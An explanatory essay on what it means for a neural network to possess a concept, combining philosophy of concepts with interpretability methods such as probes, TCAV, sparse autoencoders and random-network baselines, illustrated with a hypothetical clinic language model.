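# What it takes for a neural network to possess a concept, and what interpretability research can show

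## Concepts, neural networks and the claim that a model has learned a concept

A concept is a component of thought that a thinker can use in many thoughts. Someone who has the concept ARTHRITIS can believe that arthritis is painful, wonder whether a neighbour has it, or hope that a new drug will relieve it, and each of these thoughts contains that concept. Philosophers usually write the names of concepts in capitals, to distinguish the concept ARTHRITIS from the word "arthritis".

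Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a trained artificial neural network between its input and its output, have adopted the term "concept". They often state their findings in the form "the model has learned the concept of X". For example, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, report internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, hold that some internal states of language models function much as concepts do for people.

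Whether a claim that a model has learned the concept X is true depends partly on what the researchers measured and partly on what it takes to have a concept. Philosophers call a requirement for having a given concept a possession condition. The candidates include an internal state that represents X, a link that makes the state refer to X, a grasp of the right inferences, and the ability to combine the concept freely with others. Philosophers disagree about which are necessary.

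### The concept and its neighbours

An English speaker who says "arthritis" and a French speaker who says "arthrite" can have the same concept, and people also seem to have concepts they have no word for. The concept of arthritis stands for a property, roughly that of having inflamed joints. The property's extension is the collection of all the things that have it. The extension grows when somebody develops arthritis, but the property does not change. Two different properties can share an extension. In a small clinic where every patient over seventy had arthritis and nobody younger did, a system that identified the patients with arthritis without error might be tracking the disease or their age.

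Reference is the relation between a word or concept and the thing or kind it picks out. It does not settle which concept a thinker is using, because different concepts can refer to the same thing. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, gives the classic example of Babylonian astronomers, who had one concept for the evening star (HESPERUS) and another for the morning star (PHOSPHORUS) and did not realise that both referred to Venus.

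A thinker also stores information with a concept, and Shea follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan in calling this store the conception. A rheumatologist's conception of arthritis includes its varieties, causes and treatments, while a patient's may include little more than the fact that it makes fingers stiff in the morning. Conceptions change from week to week and can contain mistakes. The philosopher Tyler Burge argues that someone who believes arthritis can occur in muscles still has a concept that refers to the disease of the joints, which is why the belief is false.

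Because of cases like this, Shea warns about the phrase "pick out". A person who judges that a particular swelling is arthritis picks it out in a psychological sense, but may be wrong. One therefore cannot straightforwardly infer what the concept correctly refers to from a record of someone's judgments, however long. The warning also applies to networks, where the evidence usually begins with a record of which inputs produce a strong response.

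Psychologists who study "concepts" have mostly studied conceptions. They first took these to be definitions, such as "unmarried man" for BACHELOR, but they found few satisfactory definitions, and the theory did not explain why people judge an apple a more typical fruit than a plum and classify it faster. Eleanor Rosch proposed that people use prototypes, sets of properties that members of a category typically have. A penguin does not fly, but it has enough of the typical properties to count as a bird. Other psychologists argued that people store a few particular instances, called exemplars, such as a metal spoon and a wooden spoon, and compare new objects with them.

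Other researchers explained concepts in terms of theories, meaning beliefs about what causes what. When children hear about an animal that was born a skunk but now looks and behaves like a cat, they reliably say it is still a skunk. If they were judging by resemblance, they would call it a cat, so they must be relying on some belief about what makes an animal a skunk.

Most psychologists now accept that people use all of these structures, on different occasions and even for the same subject matter. The philosopher Edouard Machery concluded that there are no concepts, only a mix of prototypes, exemplars and theories. Shea concludes instead that one representation gives access to varied information, and he reserves the word "concept" for the representation. His usage is more useful for work on networks because it lets researchers separate the question of whether a model has a state for arthritis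 from the question of whether the information it has stored about arthritis is any good.

### What kind of thing a concept is

*The Ontology of Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2007) opens with the logician Gottlob Frege's 1892 complaint that people used the word "concept" sometimes in a psychological sense, sometimes in a logical sense, and occasionally in a confused mixture of both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists three main views of what concepts are: mental representations, abilities and abstract objects.

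The default view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations from which the mind builds beliefs and desires. For example, Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and these beliefs cause her to conclude that Dave is taller than Ben. If her beliefs have parts that stand for Dave, Cathy, Ben and the relation TALLER, then the arrangement of those parts explains how a physical process in her brain can also be sound reasoning. Daniel Dennett objected that thoughts do not always have such representations behind them. It may make perfect sense to say that a chess program thinks it is good to get its queen out early, even though its programmers know that nothing in it represents that principle.

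Michael Dummett and others take a concept to be an ability. Having the concept CAT, for example, might consist in being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Dummett's main argument is that explaining what a speaker means by a word in terms of an inner item starts a regress, because the item's own meaning would then need explaining. The explanation might as well stop at the word and its use. Critics reply that the ability itself needs explaining. They argue that a stock of recombinable parts explains how people can think an unbounded number of new thoughts, while a list of abilities does not.

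For Christopher Peacocke, concepts are abstract objects, the "senses" of Frege's theory of meaning. A sense is a way of thinking of a thing. Someone can learn something from being told that George Orwell is Eric Blair, but not from being told that George Orwell is George Orwell, so the two names must express different senses even though they name one man. Peacocke adds that there may be concepts no human being will ever acquire, and that a concept nobody has cannot be a representation in anybody's mind. Those who think concepts are mental representations answer that a type of representation can exist without instances, much as a word can exist before anyone utters it. They also ask how a mind can "grasp" an object that has no causes or effects, since "grasping" is only a metaphor.

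The choice among these views affects where researchers should look for evidence that a neural network has a concept. Those who think concepts are representations will look for an internal state, while those who think concepts are abilities will rely mainly on behaviour. On Peacocke's view, researchers cannot find a concept inside a network, but they could find that the network meets the possession condition for one, and Peacocke accepts that a thinker who meets it must do so by means of some internal state. Searching inside the network is therefore worthwhile on at least two of the three views, and researchers need not wait for philosophers to settle what concepts are.

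The claim that a model has learned a concept needs some account of possession. Khalidi's *Concepts* (2023) separates several questions that research on the topic tends to conflate, including what it takes to possess a concept and what happens when a thinker activates one on a particular occasion. An experiment that records a network's internal state while the network processes a passage on arthritis bears most directly on activation, and the experimenter has to add a theory to draw a conclusion about possession.

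### Networks, activations and directions

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. An algorithm sets the weights during training. It repeatedly measures the network's error, called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After millions or billions of these steps, the network performs its task well.

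A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. After "To be or not to", it should give "be" a high probability. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how developers turn such a network into a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in text and computer code, often trillions of words of it. The resulting network continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it first on examples of good responses to requests and then on human rankings of competing responses.

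Millière and Buckner also identify a common error, the redescription fallacy, which is to argue that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. The training task shaped the weights, but what computations the model now performs is an empirical question, and they may or may not be impressive.

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, or blocks. At each block, the network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. According to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), an activation typically contains several thousand numbers, and models have from 30 or fewer blocks to 80 or more. In these models, an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it.

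A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of several thousand marks a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space. Researchers score an activation by how far it points along the direction: they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. With an activation of (2, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), the score is

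2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0.

The score measures only an activation's component along this direction, so (0, 2.5) also scores 2.0, and (−4, 3), though longer than the other two vectors, scores 0.

Researchers use directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The linear representation hypothesis is that a direction can stand for a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's methods up to mid-2026, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. Where the hypothesis holds, researchers can monitor a model by scoring new activations along a direction, and steer the model by adding the same direction to its activations.

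Philosophers distinguish between the content of a representation and its vehicle. The content is what the representation is about, or how it presents the world as being. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content. On a map, the lines of ink are the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content. In a network, an activation pattern or a position along a direction is a candidate vehicle. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a blog post by a philosopher, points out that interpretability researchers blur the two when they talk about "features". In a widely read 2020 paper, Chris Olah and colleagues used the word both for things connected by weights, which must be inside the network, and for dog-related things such as heads, which belong to dogs. A researcher who finds a direction and labels it "arthritis" has found a possible vehicle and guessed its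 content.

### Five things the claim can mean

Imagine a clinic that uses a language model to read patients' messages and draft replies. Developers pretrained the model on general text and then trained it further on medical conversations. Researchers run several thousand passages through it, record the activations at one layer, and find a direction along which passages about arthritis score high and other passages score low. (They might have used a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, or a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations up into features.) They announce that the model has learned the concept ARTHRITIS. The clinic is an invention, but announcements like this one are common, and it could mean any of the following:

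1. An observer can decode from the model's activations whether a passage concerns arthritis.
2. The model has an internal state that represents arthritis.
3. That state refers to arthritis, the disease of the joints.
4. The model thinks with ARTHRITIS, drawing inferences with it and combining it with other concepts.
5. The model's ARTHRITIS is the same concept as ours.

So far the researchers have evidence only that an observer can decode the topic from the network's activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) states that decodability does not imply that a model relies on the decoded information when it predicts. Beckmann and Queloz describe a sceptic's related worry that any system that learns to predict text efficiently will develop internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text. On this view, we should expect to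 find a state that correlates with arthritis, and finding one does not show that the state is about arthritis.

Machine-learning practitioners and philosophers tend to use "represents" differently. Millière and Buckner observe that practitioners often apply the word to any activation pattern that correlates with some feature of the input, and in that usage representing is hardly more than decoding. For a state to represent arthritis, philosophers generally require that it carry information about arthritis, that later processing use the information, and that the state be capable of error. Suppose the direction scores high on a message about a sprained ankle. The high score is an error if the direction represents arthritis, but correct if it represents sore joints, in which case the researchers chose the wrong label.

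A state could satisfy all of that and still be only about text. It might register that a passage belongs with others in which "arthritis", "stiffness" and "rheumatologist" occur together. To refer to arthritis, it must have a tie to the disease itself. Some philosophers think that text can supply this tie through its writers' dealings with the disease. A concept can also represent something without referring to anything that exists. PERPETUAL MOTION MACHINE, for example, is meaningful even though there are no such machines.

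Even a genuine representation may not be a concept. In Shea's example, English speakers hear a sharp categorical difference between /r/ and /l/, but a person can hear an /r/ without having any representation of that sound to use in deliberate thought. Similarly, the clinic's direction might only make "joint" more likely as the next word. To think with ARTHRITIS, the model would have to infer "her joints are inflamed" from "she has arthritis". Many theorists would add that it must be able to combine ARTHRITIS freely with its other concepts, a requirement known as the generality constraint.

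Researchers disagree about whether a model's concepts are like ours. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that predicting language is enough to produce human-like conceptual representations. Its evidence is a task in which a model had to supply the term that best fitted a description, and a comparison of the model's internal states with patterns of activity in human brains. "Human-like" is ambiguous, since two concepts can be alike in what they refer to, in the inferences they support or in the conceptions attached to them. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, a talk abstract from January 2026, says that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that the differences may involve something essential to what people mean by "concept".

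The five claims can't be ranked so that each one implies those below it. On some theories of reference, a state could refer to arthritis even if the model reasons about arthritis very badly, and a model could reason fluently with a state that refers to nothing. Researchers therefore have to reassess evidence for one claim before using it to support another.

### How much to ask of a concept

Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts. Their examples are a dog, the colour red and words of praise, and they allow for concepts that have no natural human description. This definition suits researchers who want to discover what a network has learned without assuming that it divides up the world as humans do. They define a feature more strictly, as something that must both predict the presence of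 a concept and causally affect behaviour connected with it. They admit that usage of both words in the literature is inconsistent.

Some definitions are less demanding. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) calls a property a "machine concept" if some function of the machine defines its value for a given input. The score along any direction, even one picked at random, is such a function. Read literally, the definition gives the clinic's model at least as many concepts as there are directions, and the researchers could have reported their result without running any passages through the model.

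The survey's definition is stricter than that, but it still counts a listener's unthinking registration of /r/ as a concept, which Shea's does not. Shea requires a concept to be the kind of representation that can figure in cognition and, in creatures that deliberate, in conscious deliberation. Khalidi contrasts minimalists, who require discrimination and some power of combination and so attribute concepts to infants and animals, with intellectualists, who require language and higher cognitive abilities. Language models are hard to place in this old dispute because they are fluent in language, which intellectualists thought was the hard part, yet a model trained only on text has never had to tell one physical object from another.

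*Distinctively Human*, a commentary on Shea's later work, sets a stronger requirement. It argues that human concepts connect to sensory and other experiential systems, and that language models do not genuinely possess concepts because they lack such systems. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea declines to make this connection a requirement. He replies that "concept" is a theoretical term that people can define in many ways. A definition that required only general-purpose combination would count many more systems as having concepts, possibly including computational ones, but having concepts in that sense would not bring with it the powerful kinds of inference that people perform. He advises saying which attributes one has in mind and what they explain.

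If "has the concept" means that the model contains a reusable unit of information, the researchers can use their direction to flag messages about arthritis for the clinic. They do not yet have grounds to expect the model to object when a patient writes that the arthritis has spread to a thigh muscle, because high scores on passages about arthritis do not support predictions about the model's inferences.

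## How researchers look for concepts inside a network

The clinic's researchers could have found their direction in two ways. They could have chosen ARTHRITIS in advance and searched the network for something that responds to it, or started with part of the network and tried to work out what it responds to. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that the two searches can disagree. If a neuron responds to every picture of a tiger and every picture of a car, a search that starts from TIGER may find that neuron, while a search that starts from the neuron may lead to CAR.

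### Early methods for image classifiers

Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, uses a trained image classifier and a set of images in which people have outlined and named things such as wheels or grass. Researchers feed the images to the network and mark where a unit responds most strongly. (A unit here is usually a channel, a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image.) They then compare the marked area with the outlined area for each named concept. The score, called intersection over union, is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, so it runs from 0 to 1. Researchers name the unit after the highest-scoring concept if the score passes 0.04. In an example given in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023), Bau's team reported an aeroplane detector in a network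 that had learned to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars.

Feature visualisation, which Chris Olah and colleagues also published in 2017, does not need labelled images. Researchers start from an arbitrary image, calculate how each pixel would have to change to raise a unit's activation, change the pixels slightly, and repeat. The result is a synthetic image that strongly activates the unit, and a person then says what it shows. Without constraints, the procedure tends to produce meaningless patterns, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking images, and the picture depends partly on these. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) reproduces three images that Olah's team made for a single unit, using slightly different starting points and objectives. People may see cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies in them.

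Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that the neuron respond strongly to two distinct concepts and that changing its activation affect the network's behaviour in connection with both. Pictures alone can't establish the second condition.

### Probes and control tasks

Researchers who study language models rely more on probes. To train one, they need a set of labeled inputs and the network's activation for each input. A linear probe scores each activation along a direction and outputs "yes" if the score passes a threshold. Training adjusts the probe's weights, which are the numbers that make up the direction, until the outputs fit the labels. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on inputs it was not trained on.

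Suppose the clinic's researchers want to know whether the activations at one layer distinguish words for symptoms from other words. They pick several hundred words from patients' messages, half of them symptom words, then train a probe on some messages and test it on others. The probe is right 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Next they toss a coin for each word and give every occurrence of that word the resulting label. "Stiffness" and "Tuesday" might be labelled heads, while "swelling" and "invoice" are labelled tails. The words labelled heads have no concept in common, so a probe can learn these labels only word by word. A new probe, trained and tested on the same messages with these control labels, is right 88% of the time.

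The 88% control score means that the activations identify individual words and that the probe has enough weights to memorise an arbitrary list of them. The probe could therefore have got most of the way to 94% on the real labels by memorising them. Only the remaining 6 points suggest that the model groups symptom words together, which is weak evidence. If the control score had been 55%, memorisation could not have explained the 39-point gap. The researchers should also repeat the coin tosses, perhaps twenty times, since one set may be unusually hard to learn. If the control scores all fall between 87% and 89%, the gap is real but small.

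A small gap does not show that the model lacks the concept, because a probe that could memorise almost anything would produce a small gap even if the model grouped symptom words perfectly. A better test would be to keep some symptom words out of the training set and see whether the probe recognises them.

### Concept activation vectors

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that uses a probe to check whether a concept affects a network's output. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image classifier uses the colour red to recognise fire engines. She collects images of red things and a set of random images, records the network's activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The linear classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations, and the concept activation vector,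 *v*, is the direction perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the red examples.

She then takes a set of fire-engine images. For each one she calculates whether the network's output for "fire engine" would rise or fall if she moved the activation a tiny distance along *v*. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it would rise:

TCAV score = (number of images with ∇h(a) · v > 0) ÷ (number of images)

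Here *a* is the activation for an image, *h(a)* is the network's output for "fire engine", and the gradient ∇*h(a)* lists how fast that output rises as each number in the activation increases. If the output rises for 80 images out of 100, the score is 0.8. A tiny rise counts the same as a large one, so a high score does not mean that the concept matters much. The researcher should also check what scores she gets with vectors made from two random sets of images.

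Freiesleben reports that Kim's team found image classifiers that relied on colours, such as red for fire engines, and one that associated aprons with women. Kim's method is better than network dissection for finding such biases, because users can test any concept for which they can collect examples.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and TCAV require the researcher to choose a concept first, but a sparse autoencoder learns its own large dictionary of features. Researchers began applying the method to language models around 2023, in papers such as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

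The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes a list *z*, which gives the strength of every feature in the dictionary. The decoder turns *z* back into an approximation of the activation, *x̂*:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The *W*s are tables of weights and the *b*s are fixed adjustments, all of which the autoencoder learns. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training minimises the loss

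‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose, and it pushes most strengths to zero. A popular variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the *k* strongest features for each activation.

As a toy example, the autoencoder might have to rebuild the activation (3, 4) from a dictionary of three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can do this exactly with 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or with 5 times the third. The loss penalises the sum of the strengths, which is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so it favours the single feature. The loss does not take into account whether later layers of the original network treat (3, 4) as one thing or two.

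Real dictionaries are much bigger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used 73,728 features for activations of 2,304 numbers. Using more features than dimensions relies on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions as long as only a few are active at once. The method also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where the activation *h* is the sum of one vector for each concept present.

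The features come out of training without names. To name one, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. They usually have a language model do this, then test the description by having a model use it to predict where the feature will be active. The success rate is the feature's auto-interpretability score. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) cites the best-known case, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model kept writing about the bridge.

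### Planes and shiny tubes

Räz objects that none of the methods he reviews reliably names the right concept. Network dissection picks the best label from a fixed list, and the right one may not be on it. If nobody has outlined the shiny surfaces in the images, the method may label a unit that responds to them as an aeroplane detector. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made the same point about science in general, that the best available explanation may only be the best of a bad lot. Sparse autoencoders need no list to find features, but the problem returns when someone has to describe those features in words.

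His other objection would apply even if the list were complete. He writes that a network may see a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane, and the same images contain both. He considers this a version of an argument by W. V. Quine. A linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past cannot tell whether the word refers to rabbits or to parts of rabbits. A set of examples does not determine which concept the examples share. TCAV has the same weakness, because its users define a concept by choosing examples. Freiesleben describes someone who wants a vector for BASKETBALL but whose dataset contains no orange things except basketballs, so the vector may stand for ORANGE.

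How serious this problem is depends on the rival concept. Researchers can rule out ORANGE by adding some oranges to the other images, and they can test another rival by showing the network a matt wooden plane and a chrome pipe. They cannot use images to separate PLANE from CONNECTED PLANE PARTS, because no image contains one without the other. Deciding between those two would require a theory of what makes a state represent one thing and not another.

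Tests sometimes show that a feature represents a different concept from the one it first seemed to represent. Zhang and colleagues studied 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. For each letter of the alphabet, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. Only 5% of these features matched their letter. The one for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to have stood for something like "b near the start". One description of a "b" feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so a researcher who ran only the first test would have been fairly confident in the wrong concept.

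Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set of examples. This makes mismatches easy to measure, but it also rules out Räz's second objection by definition, because "orange" and "basketball" are the same set in a dataset where only basketballs are orange. They partly make up for this by also asking how features behave on inputs outside the data.

Räz recommends using several methods together because independent methods are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. He counts feature visualisation and TCAV as independent because only feature visualisation depends on optimising an image. They are less independent if the same person chooses the examples for TCAV and interprets the pictures from feature visualisation, since that person will think of planes both times. His other suggestion, to build artificial datasets in which parts and textures are also labelled, is more promising because whoever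 builds the dataset can include tubes without wings.

### Neurons, directions and surfaces

All of this assumes that researchers know what to label. Freiesleben argues that single units are the wrong choice. He says that part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the concept applies, and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. He considers the evidence from network dissection weak on both counts.

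Even the best examples that Bau's team displayed had an intersection over union of at most 0.3. Two areas of equal size share about 46% of their area at that score, and under 8% at the 0.04 threshold. In one network, up to 37 units counted as aeroplane detectors, while about three quarters of the concepts in the dataset matched no unit. When Bau's team removed units in a later study, the network's accuracy on the affected class fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Other researchers trained networks with a penalty on units that respond selectively to one class, and found that this could even improve performance.

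Freiesleben then suggests that removing all 37 aeroplane units would probably make little difference to how well the network detects aeroplanes. That does not follow, because if 37 units do the same job, removing one leaves 36 to do it, and removing all of them could be much more damaging. But this redundancy doesn't help the view he is attacking, since no single unit in the network represents aeroplanes.

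His argument doesn't apply to directions, because a direction may respond to a single concept even if every neuron that contributes to it responds to several. But the directions researchers find depend on which autoencoder they use. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each kind works only if concepts have a particular shape. A feature in the standard ReLU version is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. The TopK version works only if concepts lie at different angles and each takes up the same number of dimensions.

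Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which clusters of points represented concepts. They used the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. On a cluster that no straight line could separate from its neighbours, no ReLU feature scored above 0.5. In another test the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK reconstructed a cluster well only when *k* was larger than the cluster's dimension. The researchers' own new autoencoder, which measures distances instead of using flat boundaries, scored 1 on the cluster where ReLU had done poorly. It also makes an assumption, that concepts lie at a distance from one another. The researchers designed these clusters to violate the assumptions, so the results don't show how often a real language model violates them.

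Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it sentences that differed only in the day of the week, year, temperature or colour mentioned, and plotted the activations from one layer. The points lay on curves and curved surfaces, with similar meanings close together. The days, for example, formed a loop. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the Wednesday points to the centre of the Thursday points, the model's predictions also changed gradually.

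Mathematicians call such a curve or surface a manifold, although Bhalla and colleagues admit that their use of the word is "partly hope". In principle, an autoencoder can represent a manifold in two ways. A small, fixed group of features can act as coordinates for the whole surface, which they call capture, or each feature can cover its own patch. The five kinds of autoencoder they trained on Llama ended up in between, with many overlapping features that each covered part of the surface, which they call dilution. On the curve for years, some features carried information about the decade, and others were active on years with the same last digit. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account by the company where many of the team work, shows one feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the temperature surface and another for extreme heat at the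 other.

A researcher who found only the cold-weather feature would probably report that the model has a concept of cold weather. That label would fit the feature, but the researcher would miss that the feature covers only part of a scale from cold to hot. Bhalla and colleagues think this explains several disappointments with sparse autoencoders. In their view, two training runs give different dictionaries because there are many ways to divide a surface into patches, and pushing an activation along one feature often works badly because it moves the activation off the surface. The explanation is plausible, but they have not shown that working with surfaces solves these problems, and they describe their own method of grouping features into surfaces as unreliable. They also chose concepts whose values naturally form a scale or a cycle. ARTHRITIS may have no such structure, and their results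 don't rule out that it has a direction of its own.

### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to fit by chance. They did the study to warn their colleagues about this error.

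*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. Its examples come from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In one, a probe on a randomised copy of BERT, an older language model, distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones at better than chance. The comparison with the salmon is not exact, because the fish took in nothing from the photographs, while a random network receives the review and passes on a scrambled version of it. The probe therefore detects information that is present in the network, but its success does not show that the network has learned anything about sentiment.

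The paper's main remedy is to run the whole analysis again on randomised copies of the network and see how often they do as well as the original. With *B* copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1)

so if none of 20 copies matches the original, p = 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applies the test, with 100 copies, to three findings of the kind researchers often report:

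- All the layers of the trained BERT beat guessing easily on film reviews, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, though the later layers were pulling ahead.
- On parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.
- The third test used a small model called Pythia-160m and asked a probe for the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the copies kept the trained embeddings, the numbers with which the network first encodes each token, and had random weights everywhere else. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. The trained layers still did better than the random ones, and clearly so by the end of the network.

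Some findings hold up under the test, which separates what the network's layers have added from what was already in the words or their embeddings.

Sparse autoencoders fail similar checks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In many settings, the two sets of autoencoders had about equal auto-interpretability scores. Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised parts of the autoencoder. Versions with frozen or nearly frozen random parts scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and many rare. Three of the four kinds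 of autoencoder they tried recovered only 7–9% of the directions, though their reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that better statistics will not be enough, because several incompatible explanations often fit the same data. For example, a network might have two neurons that both copy the input, and an output that is on if either neuron is on. The network's behavior fits both the explanation that the first neuron produces the output and the explanation that the second does. Researchers have to set each neuron separately to find out that both contribute. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits, along with their uncertainty, and say whether they are claiming that information is present or that the network uses it. Most of this takes little computation, since shuffling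 labels or randomly rotating the activations doesn't require retraining the network. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is reasonable, since a researcher looking for ideas can tolerate false leads.

### What defenders of features can say

Defenders of features can accept all of these results and attribute them to flaws in the scores. The best evidence for this comes from Heap and colleagues themselves, who measured whether each feature was active on a single token or on many different ones. In the random networks, features tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained networks, they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers dealt with more abstract matters. A feature that is active only on the word "arthritis" gets a high auto-interpretability score because it is very easy to describe, and random networks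 have many such features. The clinic would instead be interested in a feature that is active on "stiff", "swollen" and "rheumatologist", but that feature may score no better.

The spread of tokens is a crude measure and proves nothing alone, because Heap and colleagues found the widest spread in a control where they fed the network pure noise. But the features from that control were impossible to describe, with scores close to chance. Only the trained networks had features that were both describable and spread over more tokens in deeper layers, so random networks do not account for that combination.

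The results of Korznikov and colleagues are also less damning than they look. One of their baselines, which lost only 6% in reconstruction, let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction within that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This baseline could therefore learn a good deal, so the versions with completely frozen parts are a fairer test of randomness. In the artificial data, TopK recovered 99.9% of the known directions when all of them were equally common, so the method can work on suitable data.

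Finally, amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature made a model talk about the bridge. A random network could not show this effect, because it does not produce sensible text.

This defence supports the fairly modest claim that researchers can find some of what a network has learned as directions or surfaces. Some AI safety plans depend on a much stronger claim, which critics call the strong feature hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, everything a network computes consists of features, each with its own direction and each understandable by itself, so a large enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely. A safety team could then search the catalogue for dangerous entries.

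There are good reasons to doubt the strong hypothesis. A network might count how many times it has repeated some internal step, and someone who looked only at the texts where the count was high could not make sense of it. A larger dictionary can also describe the model less accurately. If a model represents five joints and four degrees of pain separately, nine features describe it correctly, but a larger autoencoder may learn twenty, one for each combination, and so hide the fact that the model combines them. And some of what a network has learned may not correspond to any feature, just as the chess program in Dennett's example brings its queen out early without representing any rule to do so. If the clinic's researchers search a dictionary of 73,728 features and find none for arthritis, they therefore cannot yet conclude that the model lacks the concept.

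## When an internal state represents something, and what it represents

Suppose a language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. Her explanation could be true only if something inside the model represents parts of speech and sometimes represents them wrongly. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses this example to argue that researchers who explain behaviour in this way need a testable account of representation.

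Philosophers generally require three things of a representation, and Harding turns these into criteria for patterns of activations. The pattern must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as starting points that different theories can develop in different ways. The criteria apply to parts of a system and do not imply that the system as a whole thinks anything. Millière and Buckner also require information and use, and they hold that any adequate theory must explain how a state can be wrong.

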